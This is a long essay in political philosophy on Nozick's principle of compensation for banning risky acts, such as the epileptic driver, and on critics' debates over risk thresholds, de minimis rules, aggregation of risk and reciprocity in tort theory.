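Nozick's main example is a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Nobody can tell in advance whether he would have a seizure at the wheel or drive all his life without hurting anyone, and Nozick asks why he should "bear the full burden of our inability." In a society that depends on cars, the ban forces him to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick concludes that the people the ban makes safer must compensate him for this.

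But Nozick doesn't think everyone who has to stop doing something dangerous should be compensated. If you stop a man from playing Russian roulette on you, you owe him nothing for his lost entertainment. Similarly, people who live near a factory don't have to compensate its owner when they stop him from using an efficient but very risky process. Nozick needs a principle that entitles the driver to compensation but not the other two.

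Nozick first tries to decide who must be compensated by looking at the kind of activity. Almost everyone drives, and driving is important in people's lives, whereas few people play Russian roulette on others or use an especially dangerous industrial process. So compensation might be due only when people forbid a common and important activity to somebody for whom it is especially dangerous. But the same act can be described in different ways, and whoever chose the description would largely decide who was paid. Playing Russian roulette on others is also a way of having fun, and using the dangerous process is a way of earning a living, both of which almost everyone does. When a person with epilepsy drives, the act could be described as driving with epilepsy, which is unusual.

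Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people disadvantaged by a ban on acts that only might harm others must be compensated for that disadvantage. He measures disadvantage against the normal situation. The factory owner loses money if he has to use his second-best process, but he can still earn a profit in other ways, so he isn't disadvantaged in this sense. If the risky process were his only possible way to earn a living, people might owe him compensation. Nozick says the same of a man whose only possible enjoyment is playing Russian roulette on others with a gun that has 100,000 chambers, though he grants that both cases are extravagant.

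This only partly solves the problem of description. A guardian would still have to decide what is normal, and a ban on driving disadvantages people much more in a remote village than in a city with good trains. Nozick has no full theory of disadvantage and says he is not completely comfortable using a principle whose details he has not worked out.

#### A ban worth $4,000

Suppose the driver would have to spend $5,000 a year on taxis but would save $1,500 by not running a car, so his disadvantage is $3,500 a year. If 1,000 people in his town would pay $4 each for the extra safety, they value the ban at $4,000. They can compensate him and still be $500 better off, so the ban stands. If they would pay only $3 each, or $3,000 in total, they won't pay him $3,500, so the ban lapses. Nozick thinks this is the right result, because the ban would help them less than it would disadvantage him.

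With free bargaining, the driver could demand more than $3,500 to stay off the road, perhaps $3,900 if the town values the ban at $4,000. Nozick doesn't allow this, because he distinguishes productive exchanges from unproductive ones. Buying from a grocer is productive because it makes his customers better off than if he had nothing to do with them. Paying the driver to stay home is unproductive because it leaves the townspeople no better off than if he didn't exist. Nozick thinks someone who only stops endangering others should not share in the gains as a grocer does.

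Nozick says explicitly that the payment need not return the driver to the position he was in before the ban. Suppose the driver also had an evening job delivering parcels, which paid him $1,500 a year more than any work he could do without driving. Full compensation for the ban would now be $5,000. But losing his most profitable job while ordinary jobs remain open is probably not a disadvantage in Nozick's sense, for the same reason that the factory owner is not disadvantaged, so the town would still owe him only $3,500. If the town values the ban at $4,000, it gains $500 after paying him, while he remains $1,500 worse off. The ban would therefore be allowed even though his total loss of $5,000 exceeds its $4,000 value to the town.

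The test also depends on how much people can afford. A poor town may be unable to raise $3,500 even though it is in as much danger as a rich one. If a guardian collected the money by force, it would be taking property without consent, which its mandate seems to forbid. If it banned the driver and paid him nothing, it would lose Nozick's way of identifying bans not worth their cost.

Under the same principle, people who want to keep an uninsured driver off the road because he couldn't pay for an accident would owe him compensation for the disadvantage. Buying his insurance might cost them less than paying for his taxis. If they insured him, he could keep driving, and anyone he injured would receive something. This wouldn't work for dangers that nobody can insure.

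### Does fear justify any ban?

Nozick used these arguments to defend the minimal state. In the following chapter, a dominant protection agency forbids independents to use unreliable methods of justice against its clients. To compensate the independents who are disadvantaged by this ban, the agency protects them too, sometimes for less than the normal fee. Libertarian anarchists thought that no state could exist without violating rights, so they had good reason to attack Nozick's arguments about risk and compensation.

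The economist Murray Rothbard, the leading free-market anarchist of the time, thought Nozick had removed every limit on coercion. Rothbard (1977) argues in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* that if fear of "risky" activities justifies force, any tyranny is justified. The version that Mises Daily republished from his book *The Ethics of Liberty* uses alcohol as an example. People commit more crimes and drive more carelessly when drunk, so Rothbard asks why the state shouldn't ban drink and compensate everybody with free grape juice. His own rule is that nobody may coerce a person who isn't directly engaged in an overt act of aggression.

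The free grape juice in Rothbard's example would probably not satisfy Nozick's principle. If drinking alcohol is a normal part of life, a ban disadvantages millions of people, and its supporters must compensate them for that disadvantage. The supporters may well decide that this costs too much. Rothbard therefore overlooks how the duty to compensate limits bans.

But that limit protects only people whom a ban would disadvantage. A hobbyist who keeps venomous snakes could probably lose them without compensation, because most people live normal lives without snakes. The neighbours would still have to show that the risk was serious enough to justify a ban, but Nozick doesn't say how serious it must be. Rothbard's objection therefore succeeds in part, because the principle of compensation determines who must receive money after a justified ban but only partly determines which bans are justified.

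Nozick thinks people may stop some risky acts even when those acts don't frighten the public. His example is an independent who decides guilt by reading tea leaves, but only once every ten years, which is too rare to cause public fear. That seems right, but it means the absence of fear doesn't show that an act is permissible, so it matters more that Nozick gives no measure of serious risk.

Rothbard also argues that nobody can measure most risks, because measurement requires events that are random, uniform and repeated many times, as with a roulette wheel. This standard is too strict, since insurers price the risks of driving fairly well even though no two drivers are the same. His argument is stronger for a new activity with no record of accidents.

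He has a similar objection to compensation. If somebody slashes a painting that would sell for $2,000, its owner may value it at far more because he was attached to it. Asking him won't settle the matter because he can lie. The same problem could affect the ban on the epileptic driver. If his real disadvantage is $3,500 but he says it is $4,500, a town that values the ban at $4,000 will wrongly abandon it. A guardian could check his taxi fares, but it would be harder to check how much he enjoys driving.

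Another of Rothbard's arguments is weaker. He calls Nozick's account of unproductive exchange the "drop dead" principle, and asks whether two people bidding for a painting are coercing each other, since each would be better off if the other dropped dead. They are not, even on Nozick's account. Nozick treats being better off without the other person as only a necessary condition for an activity to be unproductive, and outbidding a rival doesn't cross the rival's boundary.

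### Can payment make a crossing permissible?

Libertarians also objected that payment could not justify coercion. Barnett (1977), in *Whither anarchy?*, argues that every violation of rights should be prohibited because that is what a right means. An exchange is permissible if the buyer pays a price the seller has accepted, but compensation only tries to restore what a wrongdoer has already taken.

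Robert Paul Wolff, a left-wing anarchist, thought that Nozick's theory of rights should have led him to forbid every crossing without consent, regardless of compensation. Wolff calls this "a crazy conclusion" because it leads to the paralysis problem. He says that Nozick saw this and compromised, but relied only on intuition to decide where to stop and how much people should pay.

The philosopher Eric Mack replies that Barnett assumes what he needs to prove, since Nozick claims that a ban with compensation does not violate rights. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right when he crosses the boundary without suitable authorisation, and violates it only if he also has no conclusive justification. For example, lightly striking somebody may infringe his rights without violating them if it is the only way to save millions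 of lives.

Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, reports that many rights theorists think someone who infringes another person's claim and leaves that person worse off acquires a special duty to compensate them. McCarthy's case of taking a little of somebody's medicine to save a life fits this view. Similarly, the danger could justify Nozick's ban, and the payment could make up for the ban's effects. This answers Barnett well but helps less against Wolff, who can still ask how much danger is enough to justify a ban.

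Warren (2026), the most recent critic, agrees with this defence in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick never let people violate rights whenever they were willing to pay, but thinks this clears him "perhaps only on a technicality." Warren compares Nozick's view with a stricter one that permits crossings without consent only when consent is impossible, a moral catastrophe is imminent, or the crossing prevents another crossing. Nozick goes further and lets people coerce someone whose act merely poses a risk, even when they could have asked for that person's consent.

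Warren sees the requirement of compensation as a sign of trouble, since it seems to admit that something morally questionable has happened. Warren also objects that Nozick needs a "just price" that no market has set, and that an offer at that price counts even if the person refuses it. The town could ban the epileptic driver even if he said he would rather drive than have $3,500. The exception for catastrophe might let a follower of the stricter view stop a machine that was about to destroy a city, so the two views disagree most about moderate risks like the driver's.

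### Risks that nobody knows

Warren's other main objection is that Nozick gives the dominant agency far too much latitude by permitting coercion against unknown risks. Nozick lets the agency forbid unreliable methods of justice, and also any method about which it has "insufficient information." The agency could therefore stop an independent who reads tea leaves, which people know to be a bad method, and also one who uses an excellent new method that nobody has tested.

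A defender of Nozick could say that everyone has to act under uncertainty. A householder is allowed to defend himself against a burglar who points a gun at him, even though he doesn't know whether the gun is loaded or even real. Warren answers that the burglar has already begun what people can reasonably regard as a boundary crossing, while someone who only raises the chance of one has not.

Nozick was discussing methods of punishment. A mistaken punishment can ruin an innocent person, and the independent could often supply the missing information by explaining his procedure. Applying his rule to every risky act is an inference, but his reasoning does not seem limited to courts. People living beside a laboratory may know as little about its precautions as the agency's clients know about the independent's trials. If a guardian applied the rule generally, anyone who wanted to do something new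 would first have to show that it was safe.

Compensation would be a poor check on such bans. The townspeople could decide whether to pay $3,500 only because they had some idea how dangerous the driver was. If they didn't know whether his chance of killing somebody was one in a hundred or one in a billion, they would have little basis for valuing the ban at $4,000 instead of $40. They might pay a lot out of fear or nothing out of complacency.

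Warren concludes that small changes in the acceptable level of risk or the right amount of compensation vastly change what a state may do. He argues that Nozick's exceptions therefore can't be confined to a minimal state, and that Nozick's later change of position partly reflects this. In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier libertarian position "seriously inadequate." However, his reasons concerned the symbolic value of democratic institutions and public programmes, not risk, and in 2001 he said he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian, so his later career is fairly weak evidence for Warren's argument.

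An older criticism suggests where the missing standard might come from. In the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argues that Nozick went wrong by treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. In ordinary life, everybody both creates and bears risks. The townspeople who want to stop the epileptic driver probably drive too, and their cars endanger him when he crosses the road.

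Rabinowitz accepts Nozick's ban on aggression for the sake of argument, but would handle other risky acts through public rules about who may do what. People would judge these rules by how well following them achieved some overall result, such as fewer deaths on the roads. Special principles, perhaps democratic ones, would determine who had the right to make and enforce the rules. This offers an answer to Wolff's question about where to stop, because the people who live with the risks could decide that together.

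But Rabinowitz points out that it would be strange if any person acting alone in a world without government could publish such rules and enforce them on everyone else. By the same reasoning, a guardian whose only authority was to stop force could not write them. At most it could enforce rules that people had made through a procedure they were entitled to use.

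## Is there a probability too small to count?

A guardian would not need anyone's rules about risk if rights alone settled how much risk is too much. Nozick asks how likely a rights-violating harm must be before imposing the risk of it also violates someone's rights.

Since a single cutoff probability would be the same for a bruise as for a death, Nozick considers a cutoff for expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Under this rule, an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm is at least some fixed value, which is the same for all acts. Suppose that value is $10, a death counts as a harm of $10 million, and a broken arm counts as $50,000. People may then expose someone to any chance of death below one in a million, or any chance of a broken arm below one in 5,000.

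The formula also covers harms that are certain. When p is 1, a $9 loss falls below V, so a thief may take $9 from anyone. Philosophers in Nozick's tradition can't accept this, because they hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Lowering V to the value of a pin, say one cent, reduces the permitted chance of death to just under one in a billion. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith puts the chance that making toast kills a neighbour at roughly that level. And because the tradition sets no minimum size for a theft, V has to fall to zero, which makes every risk a violation.

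Nozick thinks the question may be badly posed. Probabilities vary continuously from 0 to 1, so if we start from them and ask where to draw a line, anywhere except the two ends will almost inevitably look arbitrary. In a footnote he describes two kinds of theory that might do better. One kind would still draw a line on the probability scale, but for reasons unrelated to probability. The other would use some other way of judging risky acts, and so could forbid one act while permitting another with a higher expected harm. Nozick knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind.

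### Every risk, or only high ones?

Philosophers who believe in a right against risk disagree about what it covers. Under McCarthy's Risk Thesis, it covers every risk of harm, so a man who makes toast infringes his neighbour's right, although he is usually justified. Under the High-Risk Thesis, it covers only risks above some threshold, so making toast infringes nobody's right.

According to a summary from Stockholm University, Nozick's difficulty comes from assuming that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. McCarthy drops both assumptions by allowing justified infringements and treating a small risk as a small burden. People who want to keep rights absolute have a good reason to prefer a threshold. Barrington (2022) explains in *Deontological decision theory* that absolute duties can guide people under uncertainty if people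 may ignore small enough chances of violating them.

McCarthy needs no threshold, but his view raises a problem that some philosophers call the cheapening of rights. If a reason as trivial as wanting toast can justify infringing a right, the right must count for very little. Smith, who cites the philosopher Fei Song on this problem, thinks one could let a dying man take a stranger's medicine and still deny that a wish for toast could outweigh anybody's rights. Song's own solution is a version of the High-Risk Thesis in which consent, reciprocity or the prevention of a disaster can justify even a high risk. McCarthy is less worried about cheapening, and suspects that people don't take risks seriously enough, including very small risks to very large numbers of people.

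This disagreement would not affect how a guardian treated everyday acts such as making toast. McCarthy permits force only against an infringement that is itself impermissible, and only in proportion to the risk, so nobody may use force to stop a neighbour from turning on his gas stove. But a guardian following McCarthy would have to judge how much good each risky act does, while one following the High-Risk Thesis would have to know the threshold probability t.

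Introducing a special right against risk doesn't settle the threshold probability t. *Rights and Risk* (McKerlie 1986) considers the right not to have your arm broken. If we can't say how dangerous an act must be before that right forbids it, we will have the same trouble saying which acts a right against risk forbids.

### A hundred thousand revolvers

Suppose the builders choose a threshold of one in 500,000. In Smith's example, a man has 100,000 revolvers and a single bullet loaded in one of them. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of killing the neighbour is one in 600,000, so under the High-Risk Thesis the man has infringed no right. Yet a bystander could surely use force to stop him. With enough revolvers, the act becomes less likely to kill than making toast,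 and it still seems permissible to stop it.

McCarthy would explain the difference by the gunman's intentions, as he did with the Sunday drive. Smith gives two counterexamples. In the first, a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him a slice of toast if he plays the game on his neighbour. He wants only the toast and may regret the risk, but he is hardly better than a man who plays for fun. In the second, a man who wants no toast turns on his toaster solely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. He is malicious, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, most of us would side with the man with the toaster.

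One could object that the man who plays for toast intends the risk, because it is his means of getting what he wants. Smith replies that his means is the game, just as an ordinary cook's means is the toaster, and that both men only foresee the danger. The philosopher Sune Holm's variant of McCarthy's explanation depends on whether the risk is among the agent's reasons for acting. Smith thinks the same cases refute it.

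Smith also sees little promise in Nozick's appeal to how valuable, normal and important an activity is. If hardly anyone owned a toaster, making toast would still be nothing like shooting at people. In Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, a village's attachment to its yearly killing doesn't make the killing any better.

A threshold also gives odd results when a risk falls on many people. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. The pond would expose his one neighbour to a one-in-1,000 chance of harm, while the river would expose each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes a right, even though dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person if the risks are independent.

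McCarthy, who uses a similar case, thinks the million small infringements combine into a stronger objection, though he admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights combine. McKerlie is more pessimistic, because a theory of rights judges an act by the claims of individuals, and no individual on the river has much of a claim. In his version, the people at risk are farmers. He notes that if they transferred all their farms to a single owner, the owner's rights would forbid the dumping, but he finds the dumping objectionable even without a transfer.

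### How permitted risks add up

Suppose the guardian treats an act as force if it gives anyone at least a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and ignores smaller risks.

If 10,000 independent acts over several years each give a woman a one-in-two-million chance of injury, her chance of escaping injury is (1 − 1/2,000,000)^10,000, or about 99.5%. Her total risk of about 0.5% is roughly 5,000 times the one-in-a-million threshold, but the guardian may not stop any of the acts because each falls below it. Nozick recognised a version of this problem, in which many acts that are individually too safe to frighten anyone become frightening together. A central body could tax each act or permit only the most valuable ones, but he saw none in a state of nature that would be entitled to do so.

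People could also exploit the threshold. A man who wants to do something with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing his neighbour can divide it into 2,000 steps that each add a chance of one in two million, which is below the threshold. McKerlie calls such a series "repeated non-offenses," an example he credits to the philosopher David Lewis, and calls it a conspiracy if 2,000 people take one step each. A guardian could deal with both by treating everything done under one plan as a single act. But there may be no plan behind the 10,000 acts that endanger the woman.

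Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) shows that this problem arises for any duty that is absolute above some level of risk. There will be two acts that are each permissible whether or not the agent does the other, even though doing both is forbidden.

The natural fix is to limit the total risk, but a workable limit is hard to find. If a person may impose at most a one-in-a-million risk on another over a lifetime, two acts at one in two million use up the allowance, and the next such act is force. If the total includes risks imposed by other people, a stranger's drive yesterday could make your drive today an act of aggression. Huemer's own example is criminal justice under an absolute ban on any course of action whose risk of punishing an innocent person exceeds some threshold. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that threshold,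 millions of trials will take the total past it. If each jury instead counts only its own verdicts, then with a 5% threshold one jury could convict at 95% certainty, while another that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent would need 99%.

#### Four thousand deaths

Huemer also considers a limit on the risk to each individual. This is more workable, because millions of trials rarely endanger the same person, but it doesn't account for the number of victims. An act that gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-two-million chance of death causes 4,000 deaths on average without exceeding the limit for any individual.

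Those deaths could come about in very different ways. If a faintly poisonous gas spreads evenly around the world and each person's risk is independent, the number of deaths will almost certainly be within a few hundred of 4,000. If the act instead has a one-in-two-million chance of killing everybody at once, most likely nobody will die. A machine that picks 4,000 people at random from the whole population and kills them also gives each person a one-in-two-million chance of dying, so the guardian's threshold permits all three acts.

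The random killing is a variant of one of Huemer's cases. A soldier fighting a just war can end it by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can also end it by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroying it with a nuclear missile. Under an individual threshold of 10%, he must not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

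Nozick noticed a similar gap in the law of pollution. If a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on everyone in the United States, nobody will find it worthwhile to sue, however large the total. With risk, the total possible harm seems to affect whether a small chance deserves attention. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allows that a one-in-a-million risk to a single life may not be worth considering, but he says most of us wouldn't call a nuclear engineer irrational for considering an equally small risk of killing a million people.

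A guardian that compared risks by expected deaths would distinguish between Parfit's two cases, but it would rank the gas, the lottery and the small chance of extinction as equally bad. The builders might reasonably disagree, since extinction would leave nobody to recover from it. They would then need to give the guardian another reason to treat disasters differently from scattered deaths.

Huemer proposes to solve the problems of adding and splitting by abandoning absolute duties. If the certain violation of a right counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of violating it counts with weight p × W. W can be very large, so rights can still outweigh most other considerations. No risk is ignored for falling below a threshold, and nobody can make an act easier to justify by dividing it into steps or spreading the danger over many people.

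But if every probability counts, very unlikely disasters can determine ordinary decisions. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, borrows an example about a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one of them passes diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance that he will collide with an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and cause a nuclear war. Suppose the extra chance is one in a trillion and the war would kill all 8 billion people. That is 0.008 expected deaths, the same as a one-in-125 chance of running over and killing one person. A guardian that judged risks only by expected deaths would probably have to close the road.

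### What regulators ignore

For decades, regulators have used very small probabilities as cutoffs. They call a risk de minimis if it is small enough to ignore. Smith notes that the term comes from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as its standard for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs in food. For toxic waste sites, the US Environmental Protection Agency generally accepts a lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a yearly risk of death of one in a million as a guideline for what is "broadly acceptable."

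These agencies wanted to know which hazards needed further control or expense, not when one person has wronged another. They also apply their figures to a person's exposure over a year or a lifetime, not to single acts. A factory that releases a chemical every hour for seventy years makes about 613,000 releases. If each release gives a neighbour an independent one-in-two-million chance of harm, each one falls below the guardian's threshold of one in a million per act. But somebody who lives next door for the whole period has about a 26% chance of harm.

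An American court faced something like Nozick's pin argument in 1987. A federal law banned colour additives that cause cancer in people or animals and mentioned no minimum risk. The FDA approved two dyes anyway, because it estimated the lifetime risk at no more than one in 9 million for one and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* the court held that the law contained no exception for trivial risks. A guardian might interpret an absolute ban on force the same way unless its builders wrote in an exception.

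The philosophers Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson think such exceptions have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue in *Against the de minimis principle* that a threshold will either require people to ignore things they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. Their later paper, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022), responds to two critics, Aven and Seif, who defend the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. That defence is fairly convincing for an agency whose limited staff can't investigate everything, but much less so for a guardian that could investigate nearly everything with little effort.

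### Counting what would need explaining

Smith's alternative is roughly what Nozick's footnote asked for, since it does not draw the line by probability. If a man's toast starts a fire that kills his neighbour, everyone will ask how it could have happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, or the man had fallen asleep. If he kills his neighbour in the game with 100,000 revolvers, nobody needs a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other. Similarly, any particular sequence of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but none is strange.

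Smith calls the toast death abnormal and ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at 0. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal situations in which the act causes it, minus the rank of the most normal situations in which somebody does the act at all. Death in the revolver game scores 0 however many revolvers there are, while death by toast might score 7. On this view, people have a right that others not do anything for which the abnormality of harming them is below some threshold.

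Smith tentatively connects this right with responsibility. A man who kills his neighbour with one of the 100,000 revolvers is fully responsible, but a man who does so by making toast is not, because something outside his control, such as faulty wiring, must have contributed.

Abnormality also doesn't add up the way probability does. The abnormality of harming Ann or Bob is the lower of their two scores. So if it would be fairly normal for the chemical in the river to harm somebody, it would be fairly normal for it to harm some particular person, and that person's rights are at stake. By the same reasoning, a man probably couldn't escape the rule by dividing a dangerous project into 2,000 steps, because at least one step would score as low as the whole.

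This feature also leads to the strongest objection. If a high fence and heavy penalties for trespass kept people away from the river, the chemical could harm only those who climbed the fence, so each injury would be abnormal. But so many people live downstream that the chance of harming at least one of them may still be 63%. If those injuries are abnormal enough, dumping the chemical in the river infringes nobody's rights, even though dumping it in the pond infringes the neighbour's.

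Smith accepts this result. He could avoid it by requiring even greater abnormality, but then toast and other everyday risks would infringe rights again. He suggests that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop explaining this by individual rights alone. He also mentions that people could have both a right against risks whose harm would not be abnormal enough and a right against risks whose harm is too probable. But that would not help here, since each person's chance of harm is still only one in a million.

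The fenced river should worry a guardian's builders because dangerous industries often resemble it. A chemical plant with five independent safety systems can release its gas only if all five fail, which would certainly call for an explanation. Under Smith's account, the plant might infringe nobody's rights, however many people lived nearby and however probable the failure was. If each of a million car journeys could kill only through something abnormal, a death somewhere among them would also count as abnormal, even though at least one death is almost certain. The philosophers Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have made the general objection that risks do add up. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* that a new interpretation of maximal risk can avoid their criticisms "to an extent."

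Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to Smith's use of abnormality in decision theory, which lets people ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes. They point out that the worst outcomes are sometimes the most abnormal. Building materials, for example, usually release only a little radon, a radioactive gas, so a dangerous amount would be abnormal. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A low average doesn't make a high reading abnormal, but a high reading would need explaining if thorough tests had already found nothing. He agrees that his theory lets people ignore some extremely severe possibilities, and he thinks the grocery example shows this is right. But the example only shows that people may ignore remote disasters when choosing a shop, and it is much less clear that a guardian may ignore them when deciding what to permit.

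Another of their objections concerns two options that are identical except that one carries an extra risk small enough to ignore. Someone who ignores it will regard the options as equal, though one is plainly worse. Smith suggests a useful amendment, which is to let the neglected risk break ties. A guardian using this rule might count even a negligible risk against an act if the agent could remove it without giving anything up.

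Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also looks beyond probability, to the interests on both sides. He holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some kinds of risk would restrict people's freedom to act too severely, while a general permission for other kinds would do too much damage to the well-being of those exposed. This approach would probably permit toast and forbid the revolver game without setting a probability threshold for either. But the answer depends on how broadly we describe the act. A general ban on driving would greatly restrict freedom, while a ban on driving through villages at twice the speed limit would restrict it very little.

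## Why may people drive at all, and when does driving become aggression?

In 2024, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, according to an estimate by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. At that rate, a ten-mile trip has roughly a one-in-8-million chance of killing somebody, possibly the driver. The agency also compared drivers in Virginia Beach who had crashed with drivers who had not. It found that, compared with sober drivers, those with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit in most American states, were about four times as likely to crash, and those at 0.15% were about twelve times as likely.

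The size of the risk alone doesn't explain why drunk driving is wrong. Suppose a woman lives beside a road. One neighbour drives past her house once a week with a blood alcohol level of 0.15%, and another drives past sober twelve times a week. If her risk rises in proportion to the crash figures, the two neighbours expose her to about the same risk each week, yet most people would say only the drunk driver wrongs her. A threshold of one in a million per act would permit all of these trips, because even the drunk driver is very unlikely to kill her on any one trip.

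Several writers have therefore looked for the difference in how a driver stands towards the people he endangers.

### A trade in risks

Charles Fried, in *An Anatomy of Values* (1970), treats ordinary danger as part of a trade. Say Ann drives to work and endangers Bob, while Bob drives to see his brother and endangers Ann. If each could forbid the other to drive, both would be stuck at home, so each does better by letting the other drive in return for the same freedom. Fried thought people would agree to a "risk pool", in which they let one another impose "normal" risks of death, and would prefer this to a ban on all such risks.

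The trade looks fair because the risks Ann accepts from other people are ones she would be willing to take to pursue her own plans. It also seems to exclude drunk driving, because Ann would probably not let others drive drunk past her children in exchange for permission to do the same.

Nozick objected that the pool treats some people very badly. If a careful driver kills a six-year-old, the child has borne everybody else's risks and never had the chance to impose comparable ones. Every driver once faced this danger as a child, and children who survive will be able to drive, but Nozick thought these facts did little to help. The survivors grow up to endanger other children, and the dead child still gets nothing in return.

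Some adults never get their side of the trade either. A blind man who walks to the shops faces a good deal of danger from drivers and adds almost none to the pool. In 2023, 7,314 pedestrians died on American roads, about 18% of all road deaths, although many of them presumably drove at other times. Fried could reply that the blind man benefits from buses, ambulances and deliveries. But then the blind man is accepting danger in exchange for those benefits, not for the right to endanger others. By the same reasoning, the owner of a dangerous factory could say that his neighbours had accepted its risks because they buy factory goods.

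It is also doubtful that the trade ever took place. The boxers who gave up their right not to be punched agreed to a match, whereas Fried describes what people would agree to. Suppose a man refuses the trade and says sincerely that he would give up driving if everyone else did. If a guardian honours his refusal, the man can stop all the traffic near him. If it overrules him because the trade is reasonable, the driving is no longer permitted by consent, and somebody has to decide which trades are reasonable. People might sensibly agree to a pool in which cars go through towns at 20 miles an hour, or to one in which they go at 40.

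### Equal danger

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) compares the risks people actually impose on one another, so his account doesn't depend on agreement. Under his rule for tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, a victim may claim if the risk that caused the injury was greater than the risks the victim imposed in return, and of a different order. A pilot endangers the people below him, who do nothing to endanger him, so he should pay if he crashes on them. Two pilots in the same airspace impose reciprocal risks, meaning that they endanger each other about equally, so neither can claim after a collision unless the other flew negligently or failed to maintain his plane.

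This rule rests on a principle of equal security, under which everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

Fletcher compares a driver with people who drive in the customary way. Two careful drivers who collide owe each other nothing. A drunk driver imposes more danger than the others do, so his risk is non-reciprocal, like the pilot's. This verdict doesn't require anyone to judge how useful his journey was, which would be a considerable advantage for a guardian that is supposed to avoid such judgements.

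Reciprocity is harder to apply to pedestrians. Fletcher counts motoring among the activities that impose non-reciprocal risks on people nearby, which suggests that a careful driver who hits somebody on foot should normally compensate them. But he was unsure whether this holds if the victim is another motorist walking to his parked car. Fried would let risks that people impose at different times cancel out, but Fletcher left that question open. He also asked whether an activity's risks count as reciprocal only if everyone takes part, or whether half the community is enough.

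A child on the pavement has not accepted the risk of being run over by leaving the house, even though she would have avoided it by staying at home. Steigleder grants that people contribute to their own exposure by being in a certain place at a certain time, but he points out that they are often fully entitled to be there.

Fletcher's theory is about compensation, so it gives a guardian only limited guidance on what to forbid. He says that violating someone's right to equal security does not by itself justify a ban or a criminal penalty, because society may often need to distribute risks unequally. Badhwar makes a related point about strict liability, the legal rule that a person must pay for some accidents even if he was not careless. She says that owing the money does not imply that he violated anyone's rights. A guardian that treated every non-reciprocal risk as aggression would go well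 beyond both writers and would have to ban flights over houses.

### If everyone drives badly

In *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd points out that reciprocity excuses bad habits once enough people share them. Her examples are speeding on California freeways and using a phone at the wheel. Such habits may do more harm than good, but drivers still endanger one another equally if nearly everyone has them.

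Fletcher comes close to accepting this when he says that negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. In a town where every adult drove with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, crashes might be about four times as common as in a sober town, but no driver would impose more danger on the others than he received. If reciprocity were the only test, a guardian could protect the town's pedestrians but would have no reason to protect its drivers from one another.

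Fletcher could appeal to his principle of equal security, which entitles people to the *most* security they can all have, to require sober driving, but the principle seems to require a ban on cars for the same reason. The town would plainly be safer if its people drove sober, and safer still if nobody drove. Fletcher would have to say how much security people may give up to get around, and equality doesn't determine that.

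Hurd also argues that Fletcher's theory implies a reckless driver should pay for the risk and not for the accident. On that theory, he takes more than his share of security throughout his journey, whether or not he hits anyone. Owners of large sports utility vehicles would likewise have to compensate people in small cars, even in a year without a collision. Fletcher asks for payment only after an injury, but Hurd argues that nothing in Fletcher's reasoning supports this limit.

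Hurd also denies that there is a principled way to compare risks. An ocelot pouncing from a tree and a heavy safe falling from a rope are the same kind of risk if we call them "risks from above", but different kinds if we call them an animal attack and a falling object. Fletcher had raised this difficulty himself, using the example of a man who drives a car and a neighbour who rides a bicycle. The objection seems too strong for the road, where we can at least compare how likely each is to kill the other, and the driver is far more likely to kill the cyclist. It is stronger when people endanger each other in many unrelated ways. Hurd says that to compare the owner of a pit bull with his neighbour, we would have to include the neighbour's tractor, pond and store of poison.

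### Elbow room

Eric Mack, who defends Nozick against Barnett, starts from the purpose of rights, which is to let people live their own lives. Rights that led to the paralysis problem would defeat that purpose. Mack concludes that any sensible account of rights must leave people "elbow room" to act, so he doesn't count minor intrusions that people can't avoid when they exercise their rights as boundary crossings.

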